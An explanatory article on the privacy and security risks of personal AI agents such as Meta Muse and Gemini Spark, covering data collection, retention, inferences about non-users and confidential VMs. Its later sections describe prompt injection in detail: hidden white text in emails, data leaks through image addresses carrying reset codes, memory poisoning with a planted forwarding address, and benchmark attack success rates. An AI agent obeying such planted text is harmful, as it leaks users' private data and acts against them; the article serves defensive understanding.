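# Privacy and security risks of personal AI agents such as Meta Muse and Google Gemini Spark

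## What is a personal AI agent, and what access does it need?

A personal AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks for one person through that person's own accounts and apps. It reads email, calendars and files, and it can send messages, fill in forms, book travel and buy things. In 2026, Meta released Muse to the public, Google released Gemini Spark and OpenAI released Dots. Businesses also use AI agents, but for set functions such as processing invoices or handling customer support. A personal agent works across an individual's whole digital life, according to *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark* (2026), an explainer in the Indian newspaper Business Standard.

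Personal AI agents and chatbots are both built on a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to produce more of it. A chatbot produces an answer and a person decides what to do with it, but an agent can also take actions. The Associated Press report *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (ABC News, 2026) uses email as an example. A chatbot helps to word the message, while an agent can in theory receive a colleague's note, work out a reply and send it. Meta and Google have both designed their agents to show an approval prompt first, a request that the user confirm an action before the agent takes it. But because the agent is able to send email, a bad draft can still reach a colleague.

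Older voice assistants could also take actions, such as setting a timer or playing a song. But they have generally relied on predefined commands and supported integrations, according to Business Standard, so they mostly could not put together a course of action that nobody had programmed. An agent's model chooses the steps during the task, so neither the company nor the user can list in advance everything it will do.

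### The working cycle

The user states a goal in ordinary words. The model turns it into a plan and picks a tool for the first step, such as a mailbox search, a web browser or a program that runs code. A language model can only produce text, so it writes a request for the tool in a fixed format. Software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model uses the result to choose the next step, and the cycle repeats until the model judges the task finished, gets stuck or needs something from the user.

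An agent's model receives the user's instructions and the contents of a stranger's email in the same form, as text. Prompt injection attacks exploit this by hiding instructions in content the agent reads.

Both agents can work while the user is away. According to Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse*, closing the app doesn't stop Muse, which carries on with its tasks and contacts the user if there is news or an action to approve. Google's help page for Spark, *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, distinguishes a task (the goal), a schedule (when to act on it) and a skill (reusable instructions for how). A schedule can run at a set time, such as every morning at eight, or in response to an event, such as a flight delay, and a user can have up to 15 tasks running at once. Google warns that if a schedule runs while the user is offline, the user may be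 unable to stop an unintended action.

### Connectors, access tokens, memory and virtual machines

An agent uses connectors to read from or act in outside services such as email, a calendar or a shop. Spark came with connectors to Google's own Gmail, Calendar and Drive. According to Google's change log, *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026), Spark added Canva, Instacart and OpenTable on 1 July, and Dropbox and the property site Zillow on 7 July. Since 29 June, users have also been able to add their own connectors through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to AI models. This shifts some of the judgement about which services to trust from Google to the user.

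A connector usually relies on an access token, a digital key that lets software use an account within set limits and without its password. When someone links a mailbox, the mail service typically shows its own sign-in page and lists the requested permissions. If the user agrees, the service issues a token for those permissions. The user can later cancel the token without changing the password.

The limit to look for is whether an agent can write as well as read. Read permission lets it search and open things, while write permission lets it send, change or delete them. Meta lets Muse users choose whether the agent can only read their email or also send it on their behalf. Spark has broad write access in Google's services. It can forward and reply to emails, cancel calendar events, and rename or delete files in Drive, though it asks for confirmation before certain changes.

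Read-only access is safer, but not as safe as it sounds. Inboxes contain one-time codes and password-reset links, which the agent can read. An agent that cannot send email may also still have a browser, which it can use to enter what it has read into a web form.

The browser gives an agent a second way into a user's accounts, with fewer restrictions than the connector. When Spark works through Chrome on the user's own computer, it can access the same sites as the user, including those where the user is already signed in. It can also use a remote browser in Google's cloud, which saves cookies containing sign-in details for later sessions. A signed-in session has no separate read-only setting for the agent, so the limits on what it can do come mostly from the product's own rules. Thurrott's *Google's Gemini Spark Agent Expands to More Countries* describes how Spark in the US can, with permission,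 use saved passwords for web errands. OpenAI's Dots can also fill in logins from a password manager with permission.

Memory is the set of facts and preferences that an agent stores about its user and reuses in later tasks. In Meta's example, Muse recalls the dietary restrictions of a user's friends before sending dinner invitations. This means the agent also stores health-related details about people who never signed up for it. One sample prompt in Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) has the agent read the last 50 emails a user wrote and turn them into a style guide for future drafts. The result is a portable description of how that person writes. An agent with nothing in memory and no accounts to read would be a poor assistant, a trade-off reflected in the title of AP's *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026).

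Phones are poorly suited to jobs that run all night, so the main products use virtual machines. A virtual machine is a computer created in software, with its own files and often its own browser, and is separated from others on the same physical server. Muse runs in one that Meta calls the Muse Secure VM, which holds the user's agent, data and credentials, along with Sentinel, a separate program that checks what Muse sends out. Spark also runs on dedicated virtual machines in Google's cloud, according to Tom's Guide's *Google unveils Gemini Spark*. This setup separates customers' agents from one another, but does not by itself prevent the company that owns the server from accessing them.

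### A business trip, step by step

In Business Standard's example, an agent prepares its user for a business trip by checking flight confirmation emails, finding gaps in the calendar, researching transport and drawing up a schedule. Google's help page also uses a business trip, to London, and its other examples include a schedule that reacts to a delayed flight and a pair of skills that rebook a room and send a confirmation. To do all of this, an agent needs roughly the following access.

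| Step | Data the agent reads | Power it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flight confirmation | Search results from the mailbox; name, booking reference, flight times | Read permission for email |
| Look for gaps in the calendar | Meetings, their locations, the names of other attendees | Read permission for the calendar |
| Research transport | Web pages that strangers wrote | Browsing, which passes at least some search details to the sites |
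| Draw up the schedule | The results so far, plus remembered preferences | Write permission, if the schedule goes into the calendar or a document |
| Notice a delay and propose a new itinerary | New emails or flight information as they arrive | Running in the background, with nobody watching |
| Rebook the room and send a confirmation | The hotel booking, contact details, possibly a login and a payment card | Signing in, submitting forms, perhaps paying, sending email |

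In the first two steps the agent only reads data, but it already gets access to far more than the trip requires. The task needs one or two messages, while permission to read email commonly covers the whole mailbox. The calendar shows other people's movements as well as the traveller's.

From the third step on, information flows outwards. Google tells users that Spark may share names, contact details, files and preferences with websites while it browses, and that Spark can choose which sites to visit.

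The delayed flight step changes the user's position most because its trigger comes from outside. One of Google's sample prompts for Australian users tells Spark to add the details to a trip spreadsheet whenever a new flight or hotel confirmation email arrives. Anyone who knows the user's address can send an email that looks like a hotel confirmation. The likely damage here is a wrong line in a spreadsheet, but the same pattern would be more serious if it ended in a payment.

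### The products

Gizmodo's *Google Comes for OpenClaw With Gemini Spark* credits OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent, with starting the craze for personal agents that the large companies then joined. OpenClaw is self-hosted, which means people run it on their own hardware or on a cheap rented server and connect it to their messages, calendar, email and files. *Your AI agent will run your errands* (MK, 2026) reports that its creator, Peter Steinberger, joined OpenAI in February 2026 and that the project moved to a foundation. The article also describes an IT consultant in Bengaluru who has OpenClaw summarise his Gmail, track the expiry dates of his groceries and vacuum particular rooms of his home. With self-hosting, no agent company handles the user's data, although the user may still send data to an outside model. Whoever sets up the machine is responsible for securing it.

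Google announced Gemini Spark in May 2026 and released it later that month to US subscribers of AI Ultra, its top consumer plan. Users had to be at least 18 for that first release, according to Duke University's *Meet Gemini Spark* (2026). By mid-July Google was offering Spark to Ultra subscribers wherever its Gemini apps work, except in the European Economic Area (EEA), Nigeria, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and had begun offering it to US subscribers of the cheaper Pro plan. Spark was still unavailable in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK on 9 September, and Google had given no reason, according to Constantin's *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (2026).

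Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026 for people aged 18 and over, at first only in the US. Most of its features are free, and people can message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. It reached Canada ten days later (Blake, 2026, *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada*), Japan on 23 October, and the EU with Meta's 7 December announcement, *Meet Muse* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set Muse up, a figure that also appears in AiSeek's *Meta Launches AI Agent 'Muse' in Japan* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many of those people went on to connect a mailbox or still use the agent, which is more relevant to privacy.

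OpenAI's Dots also started in September, but only for subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which costs at least $100 a month. On 2 December, OpenAI opened them to the $20 Plus plan worldwide and extended them to the EEA, the UK and Switzerland (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that each Dot has its own cloud computer and that the user approves every purchase.

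Other personal AI agents include Instinct (from a startup of the same name), Grok Bot, and Anthropic's Claude Cowork. Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts* (2026) discusses the first two alongside Muse.

### Where harm can come from

Business Standard names three concerns about giving an AI system access to personal accounts, information and apps: privacy, security, and how much control users should hand over. These concerns describe what a user could lose. For judging a safeguard, it is more useful to ask who or what could cause the loss, and there are three possible causes.

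The provider, the company that runs the agent, is one source of risk. Even if the agent works correctly, the provider may keep a user's emails and calendar, let staff look at them, train models on them, or fail to secure them.

An attacker is an outsider who wants the user's data or the use of their accounts. They might plant instructions in a fake hotel confirmation, steal an access token, or look for a security flaw in the machine where the agent runs. The usual aim is exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone who should not have it, but an attacker who controls a signed-in agent could also spend the victim's money or write to their contacts.

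The last is the agent's own error, where nobody intends harm. It might book the hotel for the wrong week, or forward the itinerary to a client whose name is similar to the colleague's. Google calls Spark an experimental feature in early development, says it can make mistakes and do unexpected things, and describes the user's active supervision as the most important protection.

Real incidents can mix these causes, since a provider's careless design may let an attacker in, but the remedies are quite different. Opting out of model training does not protect against a planted email. An approval prompt may catch a hotel booking for the wrong week, if the user reads it and remembers the right one, but it does not affect what the provider stores.

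## What do the companies collect, and who can see it?

When someone connects a mailbox to a personal agent, the original emails stay with the mail service, but the agent makes copies as it works. It saves some in its files, includes some in the text it sends to the language model, and keeps some in its memory as short notes. Meta and Google store these copies in different places and have different rules about who may look at them.

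### Muse

Muse stores most of what it holds about a user on that user's own virtual machine in Meta's cloud. The phone apps and website connect directly to this machine. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) calls it the "system of record" for everything a person puts into Muse. Sheasha is a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that built Muse.

Muse also sends what Sheasha calls "limited data" out of the machine for inference and telemetry. Inference means running the language model, which takes far more computing power than one user's machine has. *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site XenoSpectrum, reports that the machine has two virtual processors and about 8 gigabytes of memory. The model runs outside the machine on Meta's shared systems, and the browser can too. Telemetry is automatic records of how the software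 performs, such as crashes and response times.

The word "limited" suggests more protection than users get, because anything the model needs to read for a task has to leave the user's machine, however private it is. For example, the model can't summarise an email without receiving its text.

Meta can use people's queries by default, but they can turn this off, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026) cites a Meta help page which says that the setting that allows training is on by default, and that turning it off also stops Meta from using earlier interactions in future development. Models already trained on those interactions presumably stay as they are.

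In its EU announcement, Meta also said it excludes from training interactions that contain private messages, such as emails and Instagram direct messages. Its US launch announcement in September did not mention this exclusion. Calendar entries and order pages on a shop's website aren't messages in the ordinary sense, so the exclusion may not cover them.

Meta's policies forbid it to look inside users' virtual machines. But David Singleton, a vice president of engineering at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told Wired that it technically could, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026). The rule covers only the virtual machine, and Meta did not say at launch whether employees or contractors review any of the interactions it collects for training.

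Muse contains no advertising, and Meta says it doesn't share conversations or data in the virtual machine with its ad systems. Those systems may still receive data about what Muse buys from online shops, because many shops send purchase data to Meta to measure how well their adverts work.

Users can disconnect a service or tell Muse to forget specific things. Saved conversations have separate controls. In its launch announcement, Meta didn't say how long it keeps data or whether forgetting a fact also removes the email or conversation it came from.

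Apple requires apps in its App Store to declare which types of data they may collect. *Meta Muse Ranks Second in AI App Data Collection Comparison* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Muse declares 31 types, the second-highest number among the AI apps that the privacy company Surfshark compared. Meta's chatbot declares the most, according to *Meta’s Muse AI files away your friendships, arguments, and secrets* (Bradbury, 2026), which also reports that Apple's list has 35 types. Muse's declaration includes Apple's "Sensitive Info" category, which covers sexual orientation, religious belief and pregnancy, among other things. A high count doesn't mean that Muse collects all of this about everyone, and one would expect a high count from a product that reads mailboxes, since a mailbox can contain almost anything.

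### Gemini Spark

Spark's data is spread across more places. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and the questions and answers published with it describe three main stores:

- The activity log holds the user's chats, the files they share and information from websites they visit with Gemini. Google adds only a rough location, an area of more than 3 square kilometres with at least 1,000 users.
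- The remote browser holds sign-in cookies, and Google also processes page content and screen captures from it.
- The remote computer holds code and text files that Spark writes while working. These can include sensitive details from connected apps.

Google also collects the model's intermediate reasoning steps. It can collect call and message logs, contacts and screen contents through the Gemini phone apps, depending on the permissions they have.

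The most important privacy setting for Spark is Keep Activity, which lets Google use the activity log to train its AI models and pass some chats to human reviewers. Spark works only with this setting on, whereas Muse users can refuse training and still use the agent.

Meta says it excludes private messages, but Google doesn't exclude them in the same way. According to its help page *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*, Google may train models on data that people with personal accounts share with Gemini from its office apps, including Gmail.

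The human reviewers, who include contractors, judge whether responses were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. But a chat about someone's emails will often contain names, addresses and signatures that identify people anyway.

Google tells users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. This advice is harder to follow with Spark than with a chatbot that receives only what the user types or uploads. A user who asks Spark to summarize the week's email doesn't know in advance which messages it will open.

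Google says it does not use Gemini chats to show adverts and will tell users if that changes. But if a user adds a product to Google's shopping cart from Gemini, or pays with Google Pay, Google saves the order or transaction and may use it for advertising, depending on the user's settings.

By default, Google deletes saved activity after 18 months. Users can change this period to 3 or 36 months, or choose to keep the activity indefinitely. They can also delete data manually, but each method deletes only part of it.

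| What the user does | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes chats from the activity log | The saved chats | Chats that people have already reviewed, for up to three years; remote browser and remote computer data |
| Deletes remote browser data | Sign-in cookies, which signs the user out of every site in that browser | Saved chats; anything the websites recorded |
| Clears the remote computer | Spark's working files and its history of running code | Saved chats |
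| Disconnects an app | Gemini's future access to the app | Data from the app that is already in the activity log; data that the app received from Gemini |
| Deletes an email in Gmail | The email | Possibly what Gemini learned from it, for some days |

The three-year rule is the hardest for users to avoid. Google unlinks reviewed chats from the user's account, so it does not delete them when the user deletes their activity.

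### What accounts reveal in combination

If a user connects her email, calendar and shopping account so that an agent can help plan her week, the agent can work out things she never wrote down in any of them.

A personal AI agent that can read a woman's calendar, email and shopping orders could infer that she is probably having chemotherapy, even if none of them mentions it. Her calendar might have a four-hour block marked "busy" every third Thursday. Her inbox might contain hospital parking receipts from the same Thursdays, and an email asking her manager to keep the following days free of meetings. She might also have recently ordered a soft toothbrush, ginger sweets, a thermometer and a cotton cap.

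Each of these has many possible explanations, since people visit friends in hospital and plenty of people like ginger sweets. Together they suggest chemotherapy, which doctors often give in three-week cycles and can cause nausea, a sore mouth and hair loss. The matching dates connect the calendar to the hospital, and the shopping narrows down the reason for the visits. Someone who saw only one of the three accounts would probably not have guessed.

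The guess might also be wrong. She could be driving her father to his treatment and shopping for him. The agent would then have inferred the illness of a man who has never used it, or recorded an illness she doesn't have. If the agent saves its conclusion to memory, deleting the parking receipts may not remove it.

These products are designed partly to make such connections. An agent that noticed the pattern could keep her Fridays clear without being asked. According to Bradbury, TIME magazine found that Muse's internal instructions require it to keep files on the user and the people they know, and to update these files every hour. Muse also reviews recent conversations each night to guide later ones, and learns, for example, when a quick nudge is most likely to get the user's attention. Google's Memory feature produces what the company calls "personalized insights" from past chats, and may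 draw on sensitive information in them.

TIME's findings cover what Meta instructed Muse to record. How much a user's file contains depends on what they have connected to Muse and discussed with it.

### People who never agreed

Muse's files can include how the user met each contact and arguments or tensions within a group of friends. Security researchers found the app extracting information about users' personal contacts, according to Wired reporting cited in *Meta’s Muse AI collects private user data* (Hutchinson, 2026).

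The people in these files may not know that a friend uses Muse. They have no settings page where they can disconnect a mailbox, opt out of training or tell Muse to forget an argument. Staying off Muse doesn't help much, because the files come from their friends' accounts. Someone with five friends on Muse could appear in five sets of notes, each from a different friend's point of view.

Email has never been fully private. A recipient can forward a message or show it to somebody, and the recipient's mail service stores a copy. But an old inbox usually holds thousands of messages, and few people would read them all to write a profile of each sender. An agent can do that with little effort and keep the profiles up to date.

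Google acknowledges that Gemini processes other people's data, for instance when a user asks it to summarize an email from a named contact. Google tells users to get permission before they record people in Gemini's live voice and video chats, but users could not get permission from everyone who has emailed them.

Meta excludes private messages from training, which protects people who exchange messages with a Muse user without their having to do anything. The exclusion doesn't limit what Muse may write about them in the user's files. Some privacy laws give people rights over data that a company holds about them, but people can't use those rights until they find out that the data exists.

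### How Muse makes money, and why critics distrust Meta

Meta earns most of its money from advertising based on what it knows about people, so keeping Muse's data out of its ad systems means giving up its usual way of funding a free product. According to SiliconANGLE, Muse is free up to 100 million tokens a week (a token is about four characters of text). Heavier users can pay $20 or $100 a month. Fried (2026) reports in *Meta's new motto* that Meta expects most use to be free, and quotes Zuckerberg as saying that "over time we will profit by taking a small fee from transactions".

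This gives Meta less reason to use people's emails to target adverts, but it creates a different conflict of interest. If Meta earns a fee when Muse completes a purchase, it gains when people buy more or choose shops that pay the fee. Data about users' habits and when they respond to nudges would help Meta encourage those purchases. There is no evidence that Muse does this. Google and OpenAI sell their agents mainly as part of subscriptions, so their income depends less on individual purchases.

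Critics doubt that Meta will keep its promises. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, published Calli Schroeder's *Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* about a month after the launch. Schroeder writes that many people suspect Muse is another ploy by Meta to gather as much personal data as possible. She also warns that the word "agent" can suggest a duty to act in the user's best interest, which Muse does not have.

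Critics can point to earlier privacy complaints against Meta. Techlicious notes in its coverage of Muse that the company, then named Facebook, settled with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, in 2011. The agency had accused it of telling people they could keep their information private and then repeatedly allowing others to see it. In July 2026, Meta released an image feature called Muse Image and withdrew it soon after. The law firm CMS describes reports that Meta had not notified people when others tagged their accounts and used their content. It was also unclear whether Meta would delete existing images after people opted out.

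Meta replies that users choose what Muse can access, can make it forget things and can opt out of training, and that its ad systems never receive the data. Fried accepts that the company has made a significant shift but sees a "trust gap" that only a new track record can close. Muse had been public for three months when it reached the EU, which isn't long enough to build that record. Outsiders also can't easily check that the data stays out of Meta's ad systems.

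### The confidential version

Meta's main response to this distrust is Muse Confidential VM, a version of Muse it announced at launch. The company said it would encrypt the whole machine, including the user's data and conversations, with a key that only the user holds, so privacy would not depend on Meta's staff following a rule. In a manifesto in August, Zuckerberg had promised a mode in which no service provider could see a user's information or give anyone else access to it. A company that cannot read the data also cannot give the police or a court a readable copy.

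Axios reported in September that Meta aimed to release the confidential version before the end of 2026. It was not yet available on 8 October, according to Bradbury. When Muse reached the EU on 7 December, GeekRadar described only the standard machine's controls, so the confidential version had probably not shipped by then.

A confidential virtual machine uses special features of Intel or AMD processors to stop the server's owner from reading its memory. The disk needs protection too, and All Systems Go!'s *Disk encryption using attestation for Confidential VMs* (2026), a talk at a Linux conference, sets out one way to provide it:

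1. When the machine first starts, it encrypts its disk with a random key and stores the key with a separate key service.
2. Each time it starts again, it asks for the key and sends proof of its identity, including what software it is running. Engineers call this remote attestation.
3. The key service checks the proof and releases the key only if it is correct.

Under Meta's plan, users would manage the keys themselves, so a user's phone might replace the key service. This would complicate overnight work, because the machine would have to keep the key in its protected memory while the user slept. If the server restarted, Muse might have to wait for the phone to unlock it again. A user who lost the key might lose everything on the machine, unless Meta offered a recovery method that did not give the company access.

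Encrypting the machine would not be enough, because Muse has to send text to a model on other servers. If those servers lacked similar protection, Meta could still see the contents of each task while the model processed it. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system that processes messages with AI in an environment that neither Meta nor WhatsApp can see into, with a design that outside researchers can check. Muse would need a comparable system for Meta to keep its promise.

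Even then, the mail service would have the emails, websites would receive whatever Muse typed into them, and shops and payment companies would see purchases. Anyone with a share link could open whatever Muse had published through it. Meta would probably still know who had an account, what they paid for it and when their machine was busy.

Users would also still rely on Meta's software. Remote attestation can prove which program is running, but someone independent has to inspect that program to establish that it doesn't send data out. Another All Systems Go! talk, *Running mutable OS images on Confidential VMs* (2026), says the technology reduces how much a user has to trust, but describes complete "zero trust" as "more of a marketing term than a technical reality".

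OpenAI has a team studying similar methods. Its leader, Tetali, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and attestation can give stronger guarantees than a policy can, and that outsiders can audit them. He also lists problems these systems have to deal with, including software updates and incident response. For example, a provider that can't see inside a machine will find it harder to investigate incidents there.

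Muse has to read its user's emails in unencrypted form to do anything with them, so an attacker who took over the agent could read them too, no matter who held the encryption key.

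## How can a web page or an email take over an agent?

An attacker can take control of an agent by putting text where the agent will read it, such as in an email, a web page or a shared document. The attacker does not need to steal a password or break into the machine the agent runs on. The programmer Simon Willison named this attack prompt injection, after SQL injection, an older attack in which somebody types a database command into a form that expects a name or an address. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but language models have no equivalent way to separate instructions from data.

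The company's instructions, the user's request and every email or page the agent has opened reach the model as one long sequence of text. Markers show where each part begins, and companies train their models to give some parts priority over others. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, says that Muse Spark, a family of language models, should put Meta's policies first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, and last whatever arrives through tools. Training makes the model tend to follow this order, but nothing inside the model enforces it. When Meta tested four companies' models on conflicts between such instructions, they scored between 80.3% and 86.5%, where 100% would mean always following the higher-ranked instruction.

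In a prompt injection attack, a third party plants an instruction for the agent, and the user is innocent. People often confuse this with jailbreaking, in which users try to talk a model into breaking its own rules. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't help much against prompt injection, because the planted request is usually for something the agent does every day, such as forwarding an email.

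### An inbox with one planted line

Suppose Anna asks her agent to summarise her 12 unread emails. One is a newsletter from a garden centre she has never heard of. Somebody has added a sentence at the bottom, in white letters on a white background, asking AI assistants to end their summary with the word "marigold".

1. The software around the model fetches the 12 emails and adds their text to Anna's request. Anna can't see the white letters, but the model receives them like any other words.
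2. The model works out what to write from the whole sequence. It may treat the odd sentence as part of the newsletter and ignore it, or warn Anna about it.
3. If the attack succeeds, the summary ends with "marigold".

This doesn't harm Anna, but a stranger chose part of what her agent did and could have written a harmful instruction instead.

If it had included a request for private messages, the model could have used Anna's access token to search the mailbox, then sent what it found to the attacker. Anna might still have received a good summary.

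Depending on what Anna has connected to the agent, the attacker could reach her calendar, her files, the agent's notes about her friends, and any shop where the agent's browser is signed in. Password-reset links may be the most valuable thing in her mailbox, since they can let the attacker into accounts she never connected to the agent.

An agent that cannot send email can still leak data through any tool that can load a web address, because the address can contain text (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). If the agent loads a picture from the attacker's website and the picture's address ends with Anna's reset code, the code appears in that website's records.

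The attacker doesn't need to know anything about Anna. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises it.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison calls an agent's most dangerous combination of abilities the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Anna's agent has all three. If any one were missing, an attacker could not use a planted sentence to steal her email, because there would be no private data to take, no way to get the sentence to the agent, or no way to get the data out.

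A user can put the combination together by accident. Each connector may look reasonable when the user adds it, but one may give the agent access to private files, another may bring in strangers' messages, and a third may let it post online. Willison is particularly worried about the Model Context Protocol, which encourages people to mix tools from different sources, so that no single supplier can check the whole combination.

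Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

Property C is broader than Willison's third condition because it also covers changes that send no data to the attacker, such as deleting Anna's files or booking her a room. If an agent needs all three properties, a person should approve its actions, or some other reliable check should be in place.

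Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email assistant. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, which removes A (untrusted input). But it would then miss hotel confirmations and delivery notices from strangers, and an attacker could still reach it through a trusted friend's account. Removing B (access to private data) would stop the assistant from reading the user's email at all. That leaves restricting C (taking outside actions), so that the assistant writes only to trusted recipients or waits for someone to check each draft.

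Meta's example of a travel assistant also restricts C. A person confirms every booking and payment, and the assistant can open only web addresses that came from trusted sources, not ones it builds itself. The limit on web addresses blocks the trick with the picture.

This works when the user is watching the agent. It works less well for a personal agent, because people want it to handle problems such as a delayed flight while they sleep. Meta acknowledges that background processes are hard to fit into the rule, and that a design that follows it can still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning. A useful personal agent therefore tends to have all three parts of the trifecta, and can follow the Rule of Two only by interrupting its user.

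### Planted text that stays in memory

The Rule of Two applies to a session, which ends when the agent starts again without any earlier text, but an agent with memory starts again with text it saved before.

An email or web page can also plant false information in an agent's memory for it to act on later, which security researchers call memory poisoning. Suppose the garden centre's newsletter had said that Anna likes copies of her travel plans sent to a certain address, which belongs to a stranger. The agent sends nothing that day, but it saves the sentence among her preferences. Three weeks later, she asks it to book a train and share the details with the usual people. The agent finds the stranger's address in its notes and may send the details there too.

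These attacks are hard to catch because the injected text and the action it causes occur in different sessions. A filter on incoming email has only an unremarkable line about travel plans to check, and by the time a filter checks outgoing messages, the agent appears to be following its user's own preference. The note also remains if the user deletes the newsletter.

The more often an agent updates its notes, the more chances an attacker has to get a planted sentence into them. Muse updates its files every hour and reviews conversations every night, and either process could preserve an attacker's words unless the software tracks where each note came from. Spark's saved skills would be an even better place for an attacker to hide instructions, because the agent is supposed to follow its skills.

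Agents that write software face a comparable problem, because they routinely read certain files for standing instructions about a project. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) describes a test in which an attacker could write to those files and tried to make the agent leak a dummy password-like key. The attacker succeeded against Muse Spark 1.1 on the first attempt in 24.2% of cases, and within five attempts in 68.2%. In another test of the same model, the planted text arrived in ordinary tool results such as emails, and only 0.7% of first attempts succeeded. The tests differ in other ways too, so the location of the text may explain only part of the gap.

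### Demonstrations and real attacks

Researchers have shown that prompt injection works against many real products. Willison's list runs from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator agent in February 2025, with Slack, Google Bard, Grok and Anthropic's Claude phone app in between. In June 2025 he added Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office assistant. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes the Copilot flaw, known as EchoLeak, as one that could leak data without the user doing anything. Later in 2025, the security company PromptArmor hid instructions in one-pixel type on a web page and got a Google coding tool to send out a user's credentials (Willison, 2025, *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*).

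The companies promptly fixed almost all of the flaws on Willison's original list, usually by blocking the route through which data had leaked. Blocking that route did not make the model less likely to follow a planted instruction.

All of these cases are demonstrations, not documented thefts from people who use Muse, Spark or Dots. That is weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because thieves don't publish their successes as researchers do. A victim might also see only a normal summary and, if she looked, an email that her own agent had sent with her permission. The companies that run the agents are better placed to know. Meta said that one reason for releasing its model was the chance to detect prompt injections in real use.

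### How often attacks succeed

Companies measure how well a model resists attacks by its attack success rate, the share of attacks in which the model does what the attacker wanted. The rate varies greatly with the design of the test, especially how many attempts the attacker gets and whether the attacker can learn from failures.

Meta ran several kinds of tests on its Muse Spark models before it launched the Muse agent. The tests covered only the language model, without the protections a finished product adds, so they don't measure Muse itself.

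AgentDojo tests agents on everyday tasks in banking, travel, office work and shopping, and pairs these with malicious goals such as an unauthorised transfer. A second language model, acting as the attacker, plants an instruction and revises it after each attempt based on how the agent responded.

Another test covers web research. In one successful attack, the agent correctly named the drug the user had asked about, then recommended a phishing site for checking the sources. For the harder version of this test, an outside company, Trajectory Labs, prepared the attacks in advance, and Meta repeated each one up to five times without changing it.

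The security company Gray Swan ran a third test, called ART, for Meta. It used up to 100 different attacks for each goal, taken from a private collection of strong ones. The attacks did not adapt to what the model had done in earlier attempts.

| Test | Could the attacker adapt? | Model | First attempt | With more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Yes | Muse Spark 1.0 | 11.9% | 33.8% within 5 |
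| AgentDojo | Yes | Muse Spark 1.1 | 0.7% | 2.5% within 5 |
| Web research, hard version | No, same attack repeated | Muse Spark 1.0 | 77.3% | 90.0% within 5 |
| Web research, hard version | No, same attack repeated | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.0% | 6.7% within 5 |
| ART | No, new attack each time | Muse Spark 1.0 | 6.1% | 66.6% within 100 |
| ART | No, new attack each time | Muse Spark 1.1 | 0.3% | 23.8% within 100 |
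| ART | No, new attack each time | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.1% | 9.6% within 100 |

Muse Spark improved a great deal between April and July 2026, but an attacker with 100 tries at the newer model still reached almost a quarter of the goals in ART. The hard web research test had only 30 pairs of tasks, so its percentages are rough.

Anthropic's models have improved quickly too. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Opus 4.5 resisted attacks better than the other models tested, and the success rate against some rivals reached 92%.

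The equivalent attack success rates for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, are 0.1% on one attempt and 1.0% within 15. They come from a different Gray Swan benchmark, built with model developers and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. Its 37 scenarios cover coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. Gray Swan took its 1,804 attacks from public competitions, choosing ones that had worked on several models. Among other companies' models, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time against the strongest and between 24% and 53% of the time against most.

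There is reason to be cautious about Fable 5.1's score, because the competitors wrote their attacks against other models, while a criminal targeting Fable 5.1's users would write attacks for that model. The models that the competitors targeted do worse, so Anthropic leaves them out of its comparison.

A model's score can quickly go out of date. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5's attack success rate within 15 attempts on this benchmark was 2.0% when Anthropic released it, and attacks through a browser failed in all 129 test scenarios. By September, after a benchmark update added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, Anthropic gave the model's rate as 4.8%. The testing conditions had also changed, so the new attacks may not account for the whole increase.

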